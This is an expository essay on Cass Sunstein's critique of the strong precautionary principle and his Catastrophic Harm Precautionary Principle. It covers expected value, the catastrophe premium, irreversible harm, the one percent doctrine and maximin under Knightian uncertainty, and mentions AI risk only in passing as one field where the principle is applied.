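# Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and its application to AI risk

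## Why Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is a rule for regulating risk that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in the 2000s. Under it, governments should take special precautions against an activity whose worst case is a catastrophe, as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create comparable dangers. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because some people think AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Sunstein used AI as one of his examples in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024).

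Sunstein arrived at the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle by criticizing the broader precautionary principle. That principle, "better safe than sorry" as a rule of law, goes back at least to German environmental policy of the 1970s, and versions of it appear in more than a dozen international documents. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), Sunstein counted at least twenty definitions, not all of them compatible. He ranks them from weak to strong and rejects only the strong ones.

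### Weak and strong precaution

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This is a modest demand, because it applies only to grave threats and cost-effective remedies and rules out only one reason for delay. It does not change who bears the burden of proof under national law, and a regulator must still make a case, but can do so with incomplete evidence.

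The best-known statement of the strong version is one that 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists agreed at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the full text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It drops the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective", and it places the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". It does not specify what the proponent has to prove or to what standard, though both matter a great deal.

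The final declaration of the first European Seas at Risk conference, held in Copenhagen in October 1994 according to its proceedings, is harsher still. Under the declaration, when the worst that an activity could do is grave enough, even slight doubts about its safety justify prohibiting it. The declaration keeps a threshold of seriousness, which Wingspread dropped, but its remedy is an outright halt, regardless of how likely the worst case is or what the halt would cost.

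In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein calls the weak versions of the principle a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its dangers were certain, and the weak principle is a fair answer to them. Sunstein focuses his argument on a strong version, which requires the state to regulate any possible danger to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the economic cost. The risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, but once it does, the principle creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls.

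### The paralysis argument

The usual complaint against strong precaution is that it would bankrupt anyone who followed it. Sunstein thinks this complaint is right as far as it goes but misses something. A poorer future is itself a harm, so why would the principle not require precautions against that as well? His own objection starts from this oddity:

1. Every option open to a regulator, including doing nothing, creates some possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
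2. The strong principle forbids any option that creates such a risk, unless someone shows it to be safe.
3. So the strong principle forbids every option.

Drug approval is one of Sunstein's examples. A new medicine may injure the people who take it, so the principle requires the government to keep it off the market until long trials have shown it to be safe. During the trials, patients whom the drug would have saved die, a problem economists call the "drug lag". The principle therefore also forbids the testing requirement, because it may kill people and nobody can prove in advance that it won't. Shorter trials would violate the principle too, since they would expose some patients to a dangerous drug and still make others wait.

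The harm in that example comes from lost benefits. Similarly, a ban on genetically modified food guards against ecological damage but may also keep cheaper, more nutritious crops such as "golden rice" from people who need them. Other bans replace one hazard with another. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some asbestos substitutes are also carcinogenic.

An expensive rule may also cause deaths in a more general and more disputed way, by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or every $15 million of regulatory spending. He applies them to a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year. That spending implies about 28 deaths a year at the first rate and 13 at the second. The rule itself might have saved more than a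 hundred lives a year, or as few as five. Sunstein does not vouch for these rates, and other economists he cites consider such an effect possible but unlikely. This uncertainty hardly matters to his argument, because the strong principle requires only that a harm be possible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the principle must reject one of them. The first premise is hard to deny, but it is a generalisation, since Sunstein calls forgone benefits and substitute risks "the rule, not the exception". It also depends on a very low threshold for a "possible risk". With a higher threshold, some options would count as posing a possible risk and others would not, so the principle would distinguish between them.

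The second premise looks more vulnerable. The Wingspread text refers to "an activity" and its "proponent", which can be read as covering companies but not the governments that regulate them. On that reading, a ban needs no proof of safety, and the principle clearly requires the activity to stop. But applying the principle then means counting deaths from the drug and leaving out deaths from waiting for it. Counting only the first needs a justification, and the principle doesn't provide one.

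### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many people find the strong precautionary principle clear even though, in Sunstein's view, it gives no guidance. He argues that it seems clear because the people applying it see only some of the risks, and that five familiar habits of mind determine which ones they see.

Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it far more highly than people who had not. People see harm from a new technology as a loss from the status quo, but they see the lives it might save as a gain, so they give those lives less weight. Loss aversion often goes with a belief that nature is benign, which leads people to treat the natural state of things as the baseline and human intervention as the threat. Sunstein counters this belief with figures from England, where only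 25 of the 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation came from human sources.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. Heat waves mostly do not frighten the public the way air crashes do, although the Chicago heat wave of 1995 killed more than five hundred people.

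Probability neglect goes further, because people hardly consider likelihood at all. In a study that Sunstein relies on, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants what they would pay to avoid an imagined penalty. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, close to the expected loss of $19.80. When the penalty was a painful electric shock, the median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance, an increase of less than half even though the shock was 99 times as likely.

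The last habit, which Sunstein considers the most important, is neglecting side effects, or "system neglect." The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to run a computer-simulated region by choosing remedies for poverty, disease or lack of water. Many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters by fixing one problem at a time. For example, adding cattle led to overgrazing. A real case occurred in New York in 1993, when parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, though the risk to a child was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

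This explains the principle's appeal, but it doesn't show whether any particular fear is correct. A fear that began with a vivid image may still be correct, and Sunstein says in the same article that the facts seem to warrant strict controls on greenhouse gases. He also grants that some extra caution about new hazards makes sense because their probabilities may be unknown, but he thinks people are much more wary of new things than this justifies.

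### How many people hold the strong version?

One could object, with good reason, that Sunstein is criticizing a version of the principle so extreme that hardly anyone holds it. The SEHN text goes on to require "an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action", a sentence that Sunstein omits when he quotes the statement. Drafters who ask for a comparison of alternatives do not obviously mean to forbid all of them. The European Commission, which adopted the principle in 2000, wanted precautions to be proportionate and based on a study of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein finds most of that sensible.

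Yet the strong version has had real supporters. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity should not go ahead if its possible harms "are not fully understood". In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle requires stopping risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), a shorter version of his argument, Sunstein fairly cites the Charter and the Wingspread Statement as examples of the strong form.

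The paralysis argument refutes only one unqualified rule, so the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the argument rules out precaution in general. Sunstein answers that an amended principle becomes "much less distinctive" and starts to look like ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. That seems hasty. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein borrows, lists versions that are neither empty nor paralysing, such as a duty to install the best available technology unless the operator can show that there is no appreciable risk. One can also limit the principle to a certain class of harms and let costs count against it, as Sunstein later did for catastrophes.

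Another defence of the principle is that it is fair, because precaution protects the poor, who suffer most when things go wrong. Sunstein accepts this argument for climate change but denies that it holds generally. For example, strict European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in nuts and grain, were projected to prevent one death a year in a region where liver cancer kills 33,000 people annually. World Bank economists expected the limits to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64%.

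### The terms of the alternative

Weighing the risks on every side requires common measures. One is the expected value of a choice, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,980 has an expected value of minus $19.80, slightly better than a certain loss of $20, though most people would rather lose the $20. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with its benefits, expressing both in money as far as possible. For deaths, it uses the value of a statistical life, the amount regulators assign to avoiding one expected death. They infer this amount from what people pay for small reductions in risk or accept for small increases. If each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to avoid one expected death.

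Cost-benefit analysis can also fail to give clear guidance. Sinden, in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004), points to Sunstein's own study of the arsenic rule, where reasonable assumptions put the benefits anywhere from $13 million to $3.4 billion. Since the costs were about $200 million, the analysis could support or oppose the rule. She admits that most legal standards have this problem, but thinks it is worse for one that presents itself as objective. She suggests that an absolute standard may work better where ecological harm is irreversible. As the Center for Progressive Reform has pointed out, Sunstein had already conceded in *The Cost-Benefit State* (2002) that cost-benefit analysis may be the wrong tool for irreversible losses.

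The calculation also assumes that someone knows the probabilities. Following the economist Frank Knight, Sunstein uses "risk" for situations in which people can identify the possible outcomes and assign each a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can identify the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities. One example, which Sunstein takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, is whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Under ignorance, people cannot even list the possible outcomes. A problem may move from ignorance to uncertainty to risk as people learn more, which is sometimes a reason to wait.

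The 2003 article contains a hint of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle that Sunstein later proposed. He wrote that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention" and a lot of money, even though it amounts to one expected death. He did not say how much more than one ordinary death this risk should count for, and he proposed no replacement for the strong precautionary principle.

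### Sunstein's works on precaution

- 2003: "Beyond the Precautionary Principle" sets out the paralysis argument in full.
- 2005: The book *Laws of Fear* offers a first substitute, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". A review in the magazine America describes it as limiting precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution.
- 2006: *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, in the Cornell Law Review, pairs the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle with a second principle for irreversible harms. In May comes *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which bases the principle on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of huge losses, politicians' habit of delay, and the difference between risk and uncertainty. Its main example is climate change.
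- 2007: *Worst-Case Scenarios* treats the subject at book length.
- 2020: "Maximin", in the Yale Journal on Regulation, takes up the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- 2024: "Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context" draws on that essay and adds artificial intelligence to the examples.

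## The principle when probabilities can be estimated

Sunstein's replacement for the strong precautionary principle applies only to catastrophes. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* provisionally defines a catastrophe as an event that kills millions of people. This excludes most of the risks regulators deal with, including arsenic and asbestos from his earlier examples. He doesn't apply this threshold strictly, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* he reasons the same way about 10,000 deaths.

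Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts unlikely disasters, but Sunstein gives three reasons for a separate principle to cover them. First, people sometimes underestimate how much an enormous but very unlikely loss matters. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, because the voters who bear the costs can punish them and many of the people who benefit can't vote yet. Third, sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two reasons suggest that governments will neglect the calculation, but they don't change its result.

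People sometimes underreact to unlikely dangers, as the first reason assumes, and sometimes overreact, as Sunstein's work on probability neglect suggests. Much depends on how vivid the danger is. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), Sunstein pointed out that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gases, was expected to cost. Americans had seen the September 11 attacks but had no comparable image of climate change. Requiring officials to multiply harm by probability would restrain them when a danger is vivid and push them to act when it is not.

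### The modest version

Under the modest version of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should follow expected value even when the worst case is extremely unlikely. Sunstein's example is a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, which equals 200 expected deaths. If the value of a statistical life is $6 million, eliminating the risk is worth up to $1.2 billion, or only $6 for each of the 200 million people at risk.

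The same arithmetic implies that a catastrophe does not deserve less attention just because it is improbable. City Journal's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* quotes Sunstein's comparison of a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths with a 50% chance of 200 deaths. Each comes to 100 expected deaths, so he concludes that the first deserves no less attention than the second.

### The catastrophe premium

Sunstein thinks multiplying deaths by their probability can still undervalue a catastrophe. The modest version treats the loss of 200 million people as a million times as bad as the loss of 200, but the survivors of the larger disaster might have no working government, hospitals or food supply. More people would die as a result, and those who lived might lose most of what they valued. Risk researchers call the way one large loss sets off others "social amplification". The stronger version therefore adds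 a catastrophe premium, so that regulators spend more on preventing the disaster than the immediate deaths would justify.

If the collapse following the 200 million deaths were as bad as the deaths themselves, eliminating the one-in-a-million risk would be worth $2.4 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Much of the extra $1.2 billion is consistent with expected value, because a complete count would have included later deaths, such as those from famine, from the start. A regulator could also add weight out of aversion to very large losses, as people do when they buy insurance that costs more than it will pay out on average. This added weight needs a separate defence, since it means accepting more expected deaths overall to make the worst outcome less likely.

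Either way, Sunstein keeps the premium bounded. Precautions use money that could save lives elsewhere, and some create catastrophic risks of their own. If the weight on catastrophe had no limit, the smallest chance of one would outrank every other consideration. Almost every policy has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so regulators would be paralyzed, as they are under the strong principle. This reasoning doesn't settle how large the premium should be, so two regulators who accept the stronger version could still disagree by a factor of ten about what to spend.

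### The one percent doctrine

The one percent doctrine was a real policy without a bound. In November 2001 advisers told the American vice president, Dick Cheney, that Osama bin Laden had met a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Cheney replied that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear bomb "as a certainty in terms of our response", according to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books (2008). The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark and gave the doctrine its name.

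Suppose the bomb would kill 500,000 people. Under the modest version, a 1% chance of that is 5,000 expected deaths, and preventing it is worth $30 billion. So Cheney was right that a 1% chance deserved a serious response. But treating it as a certainty means counting all 500,000 deaths, which at the same rate would justify spending $3 trillion.

The stronger version could close that gap only with a premium that multiplied the stakes by 100. That premium would also have to shrink as the disaster became more likely. Cheney's doctrine multiplies the stakes by 50 at a probability of 2% but only by 2 at 50%, although the bomb would do the same damage in each case. Sunstein's premium depends instead on how bad the disaster would be.

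Sunstein's main complaint is that the doctrine takes too little account of the downsides of the response. Even a disaster that is certain to happen doesn't justify every possible measure against it. A cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon into an American port, and a strict reading of the doctrine would seem to require the United States to close its borders completely. As City Journal explains, the shutdown might itself kill thousands of people by deepening poverty around the world. Waldron applies the point to Iraq. Officials who believed there was at least a 1% chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction could use the doctrine to support an invasion, and the invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths.

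People have also applied such reasoning selectively. After Suskind's book appeared, Sunstein wrote on his blog that Cheney was in effect endorsing a precautionary principle, and that one could read Al Gore as defending the same principle for climate change, as Cayman Compass recalled in *Going Cheney on climate* (2009). The philosopher Chris Bertram also compared the two cases in *The one per cent doctrine* (2008), a post on Waldron's review. Even a determined sceptic, he argued, would have to put the probability of man-made warming above 1%, yet the American government did not treat warming as certain. In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), Sunstein described one camp in the surveillance debate taking precautions against terrorism and the other against losses of privacy and liberty, with each attending to only some of the risks.

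### Irreversible harm

Sunstein paired this principle with another, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should pay extra to avoid losses they can't undo. In his fuller account, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back. The principle therefore needs a narrower definition of irreversibility, and the one he finds most useful comes from economics.

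In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. The government can preserve the forest now and still allow logging later, but it can't undo logging. When officials expect to learn more about the forest's value, preserving it has an additional benefit, called option value.

An example with invented numbers shows where the benefit comes from. Logging the forest would bring in $100 million, this year or next. Officials don't know what the forest is worth standing, but a study due in a year will determine that value. It is equally likely to be $150 million or $20 million.

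- If officials must choose once and for all today, the standing forest has an expected value of $85 million. Logging is better by $15 million.
- If they wait, they will keep the forest when it proves to be worth $150 million and log it when it proves to be worth $20 million. They end up with either $150 million or $100 million, which averages $125 million.

Waiting is worth $25 million more than logging today, so the government should accept any cost of delay below that amount. The whole gain comes from being able to act on the study, because the example assumes that officials are risk-neutral and give forests no special weight. If no study were coming, or if its result couldn't change the decision, the option value would be zero.

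The judge Richard Posner used this reasoning to support early action on climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so modest cuts now preserve the option of stopping the warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein considers the argument correct but incomplete, because precautions are often irreversible too. A company that replaces its power stations to meet an emissions rule gives up the option of waiting to learn how serious the danger is, and it can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. Switching from coal to nuclear power may also replace one lasting environmental risk with another.

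Option value can therefore favour delay as easily as action. Suppose a sea wall costs $100 million and has no resale value, and there is an even chance that next year's measurements will show it to be unnecessary. Waiting saves an expected $50 million, minus the expected damage from the sea in the meantime. Fisher himself wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether these considerations favour investing more or less against climate change now.

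This puts the two principles in tension, because the risk of catastrophe favors spending early, while the risk of irreversible spending can favor waiting for better evidence. One way to decide between them is to ask whether that evidence will arrive in time to be useful. A year's delay over the forest loses little, but a delay that lasts until the catastrophe is under way loses the option it was supposed to protect. For climate change, Sunstein thought by 2008 that "wait and learn" had become increasingly implausible and that the losses from warming justified the sunk costs of cutting emissions. He thought this even though the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had calculated in 2000 that a ten-year delay would cost very little.

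People who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that the species is unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, which option value doesn't capture. Sunstein takes this seriously, but he says it supports a certain way of thinking about the loss, not any particular level of spending. He concedes that if "irreversible" just means very serious and permanent, the second principle becomes part of the first, or of a broader principle about significant harms.

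### Four limits

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* sets four limits on precautions against catastrophe. The most important is that regulators must count the catastrophic risks that the precautions themselves create. Consider again the one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, and a $500 million programme that would halve it. The programme would prevent 100 expected deaths, a benefit worth $600 million, which exceeds its cost. If it also introduced a one-in-five-million chance of another disaster of the same size, it would add 40 expected deaths. The benefit would then fall to $360 million, and the programme would fail because it costs more than that.

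Regulators should also choose the cheapest means that will work. If a $200 million programme had the same effects as the $500 million one, it would pass even after they counted the new risk.

The third limit concerns who bears the burden. A precaution can do more good than harm overall and still fall hardest on the people who can least afford it. Higher energy prices, for example, take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. Sunstein also accepts that those who caused a danger may owe something to those it threatens. According to City Journal, he suggests that Americans, who grew rich while producing emissions, have a special obligation to help poorer people in Africa and India.

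Finally, the total cost matters, even when the danger is catastrophic and no cheaper remedy exists. Sunstein illustrates this limit by comparing two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, won American support under Ronald Reagan because the technology was feasible and the benefits to the United States far exceeded the costs. But Americans judged the Kyoto Protocol too costly for what they would get in return.

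### Objections to the cost-benefit basis

Waldron thinks the Kyoto comparison is also the weakest part of the book. Sunstein devotes a long chapter to defending the American position by counting only costs and benefits to Americans, although much of the damage from American emissions falls on other countries. He acknowledges that this may be morally inappropriate and even says one could view emissions as a kind of tort, a wrong for which the polluter owes compensation. Waldron complains that Sunstein then does little with this idea and returns to the calculations.

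Waldron also criticizes how those calculations value lives. They rely on what people would pay to avoid a risk, and poor people would pay less because they have less money. Someone without $100,000 can't pay that much to escape a 10% chance of fatal cancer, so the method values this person's life at under $1 million. In a catastrophe that mainly threatened poor countries, the method could assign a low dollar value to millions of lives.

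Sunstein replies that the people a regulation protects usually pay for it. When the government orders carcinogens removed from drinking water, for example, the water company raises its customers' bills. He asks why anyone should have to pay more for a reduction in risk than he or she thinks it is worth. This is a good answer for drinking water, where the same people pay and benefit, but a poor one for greenhouse gases, where an American driver would pay for a precaution against flooding that a family in Bangladesh faces. Using one figure for everyone, such as the $6 million in Sunstein's example, would remove the bias against the poor, but the figure would no longer reflect what each person is willing to pay, which was his reason for using such figures.

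People who don't yet exist can't pay anything, which Pablo Stafforini, in a comment on Bertram's post, called a more fundamental difficulty than the one about the poor. Cost-benefit analysis counts future people only as far as present people care about them, and a catastrophe may affect a great many future people. The catastrophe premium could cover part of the loss to them, but only if regulators decide on other grounds that future people should count.

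Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, rejects this weighing for some harms. *Climate Change, Human Health, and the Post-Cautionary Principle* (2007) discusses climate policy in general and mentions Sunstein only in a footnote, as a prominent critic of precaution. Heinzerling begins with the European heat wave of 2003, which killed at least 20,000 people. Researchers later judged it likely that greenhouse gases had more than doubled the risk of a summer that hot. She argues that scientists knew enough by the late 1980s to justify aggressive action, and that governments that still permit emissions do so knowing that people will die. American criminal, regulatory and civil law condemns knowing killing, and Heinzerling sees no reason to excuse it just because it happens on a global scale.

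Sunstein could reply that regulators knowingly cause deaths whichever way they decide. An agency that delays a good drug also knows that some patients will die, and a ban on knowingly killing people doesn't settle what it should do. The reply is only partly convincing, because most legal systems distinguish killing people from failing to save them, and emitting a dangerous gas looks more like killing. But Heinzerling's argument depends on knowing that people will die, so it applies to heat deaths that scientists confidently expect, and much less clearly to a one-in-a-million catastrophe that will probably kill nobody.

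Other reviewers of *Worst-Case Scenarios* doubted that governments could use its advice. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2007) recommended the book as the most accessible treatment of the subject but asked for more on how well governments handle such problems. The request is fair because Sunstein justifies the principle partly by pointing out that politicians delay, yet the principle gives them no new incentive to stop. Times Higher Education's *Between Iraq and a hard place* found almost nothing in the book about the media, organised groups and political leaders who shape public fears. Strategic Studies Quarterly said that the book connected too many loosely related ideas and never answered the "so what" question.

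The objection in City Journal is more basic. Leaders have no record from which to estimate the probability of many of the dangers on which they most need guidance, and the uncertainty grows the further ahead they look. Safety officials can estimate next year's road deaths because they know that about 40,000 Americans died on the roads last year. Sunstein's arithmetic also works for asteroid impacts, whose frequency astronomers can estimate from craters and counts of nearby objects, but there is no comparable record for estimating the probability of a terrorist group's first nuclear bomb.

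## The principle when probabilities are unknown

The most aggressive version of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is for cases where nobody can estimate a danger's probability, so regulators can't multiply it by the harm. Legal scholar Daniel Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) lists Sunstein's versions in order of increasing strictness and puts this one last. Regulators who follow it identify the worst-case scenario and try to eliminate it. They are applying maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

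### Bounded uncertainty

Regulators don't need maximin every time they lack an exact probability. Sunstein calls it "bounded uncertainty" when they know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 5%. A very narrow range is close to ordinary risk, and a range from 1% to 99% is close to what he calls "pure" Knightian uncertainty.

A decision can be clear even when the probability is known only within a fairly wide range. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $6 trillion at $6 million per life, and its probability is between 1% and 5%. Eliminating the danger is then worth between $60 billion and $300 billion. At any probability in that range, a $40 billion precaution is worth its cost and a $400 billion one is not. The exact probability matters only for precautions that cost between $60 billion and $300 billion. Sunstein recommends a similar method,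 breakeven analysis. In his example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits could be between $150 million and $5 billion, so the government should adopt it.

Breakeven analysis fails when the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion. Regulators might then treat every outcome as equally likely, a rule known as the Principle of Insufficient Reason. Sunstein considers it arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The probabilities also depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A catastrophe gets a probability of 50% if the only other outcome is "no catastrophe", but 25% if one splits "no catastrophe" into mild harm, no effect and benefit.

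### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general rule. He thought it plausible in special circumstances, and most plausible when three conditions are fully met:

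1. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to build what he called a core precautionary principle. He began with a choice between one option that will bring either $100 or a bullet and another that will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, some people might take the risk for the extra money. But if nobody can say how likely the bullet is, and the chooser doesn't much care about another $50, taking the risk looks foolhardy.

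Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said the same of genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that no single scale of strictness can rank those practices.

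Gardiner also required the outcomes to be "realistic", so that regulators need not respond to every disaster someone can imagine. Many defenders of precaution add such a requirement, and the philosopher Hopster notes that one of them calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". But anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that regulators can't set the threshold properly without numerical probabilities. They might accept a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident but not a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Once they have those probabilities, he says, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

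That goes too far, since someone can know that a probability is above a threshold without knowing how far above it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by scientific criteria such as coherence with other knowledge, analogy and precedent. These criteria could separate a danger with a known mechanism from mere speculation without estimating its probability. Still, the requirement assumes that regulators can rule out the lowest probabilities, so the uncertainty is not pure.

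### Triviality and infinite risk aversion

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, beginning with the one he finds weakest. Critics say that Rawls's conditions make the argument trivial, since people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that this is a problem, because the precautions people argue about are usually expensive. Following maximin on climate change would mean enormous immediate spending and much higher energy prices, probably with more unemployment and poverty. He finds it implausible that governments could care very little about such losses, as Rawls's second condition requires. A defender of maximin therefore has to drop that condition and show that the rule makes sense even when following it causes large losses, which Sunstein thinks is far from obvious.

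According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred suggests keeping the condition but interpreting "caring little for gains" to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A very expensive precaution could then still qualify. This interpretation works best when the gains are luxuries, and is much harder to accept when they include life-saving medicines or food.

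Economists also objected to Rawls that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. Suppose one option offers great wealth and welfare, with a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. A second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires people to choose the second option because its worst outcome is slightly less bad.

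Sunstein rejects this objection for pure Knightian uncertainty. The example is persuasive because it includes probabilities, and pure uncertainty has none. He concedes that the objection can succeed when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate the risk, even though every probability in the range is small.

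His reply doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because we don't need probabilities to see how extreme maximin is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The choice would be the same if the 15 were 15 million.

### Does Knightian uncertainty exist?

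Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", since their choices reveal those probabilities. Someone who refuses to pay $10 to avoid a possible loss of $1,000, for example, acts as if the chance of the loss is below 1%.

Phillips-Robins makes the same argument about policy. People may say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still have to decide whether to take the train, and they would stay home if they thought an attack at all likely. Policymakers must also choose among the available options, including doing nothing. He concludes that policymakers always rely on implicit probabilities and that "deep uncertainty", his term for situations without numerical probabilities, is an incoherent idea in practical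 policymaking.

He supports this with the Dutch book argument, which says that people who break the rules of probability can end up with bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a woman bets as if there is a 30% chance of war next year and a 50% chance of no war. She will charge $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if war breaks out, and $50 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. If she sells both, she collects $80 and has to pay out $100 whether or not there is a war. To avoid this, she must keep track of her probabilities and make them add up to 100%.

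The argument assumes that a rational person will take at least one side of any bet. A woman with no idea whether war is coming could refuse to sell either ticket and lose nothing. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers can't refuse, because every policy, including inaction, is a bet that its benefits will exceed its costs, and society bears the loss if they get it wrong.

Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities, but says that Knight was concerned with objective ones. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 balls. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one costs $1,000, but nobody will disclose how many there are of each. If a person agrees to draw, that reveals nothing about what is in the urn. Elster similarly argued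 that a political scientist can always be made to give a number about Norway in the year 3000, but it doesn't follow that anyone should act on it.

Phillips-Robins replies to Elster that people can't avoid making estimates, so they should respond to bad ones by making better ones. He adds that the biases that distort estimates also distort rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. This is good advice where there is evidence to improve the estimate, but having to choose doesn't create such evidence. If an agency refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe, an observer can infer that it put the probability below 1%. The agency can't use that inference to decide whether to refuse, because the inference depends on what the agency decides.

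Friedman's claim is also doubtful as a description of how people behave. Farber describes a classic experiment with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other holding red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability explains this, because people who think the unknown urn is less than half red should prefer it when betting on blue. Psychologists and economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Farber thinks it is often reasonable outside the laboratory, where not knowing the odds may be a sign that one has misunderstood the situation in other ways.

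Sunstein has the stronger argument about whether uncertainty exists, but this doesn't show that maximin is the right response to it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, consider maximin and its opposite, maximax, "equally rational" under such uncertainty. Maximax means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

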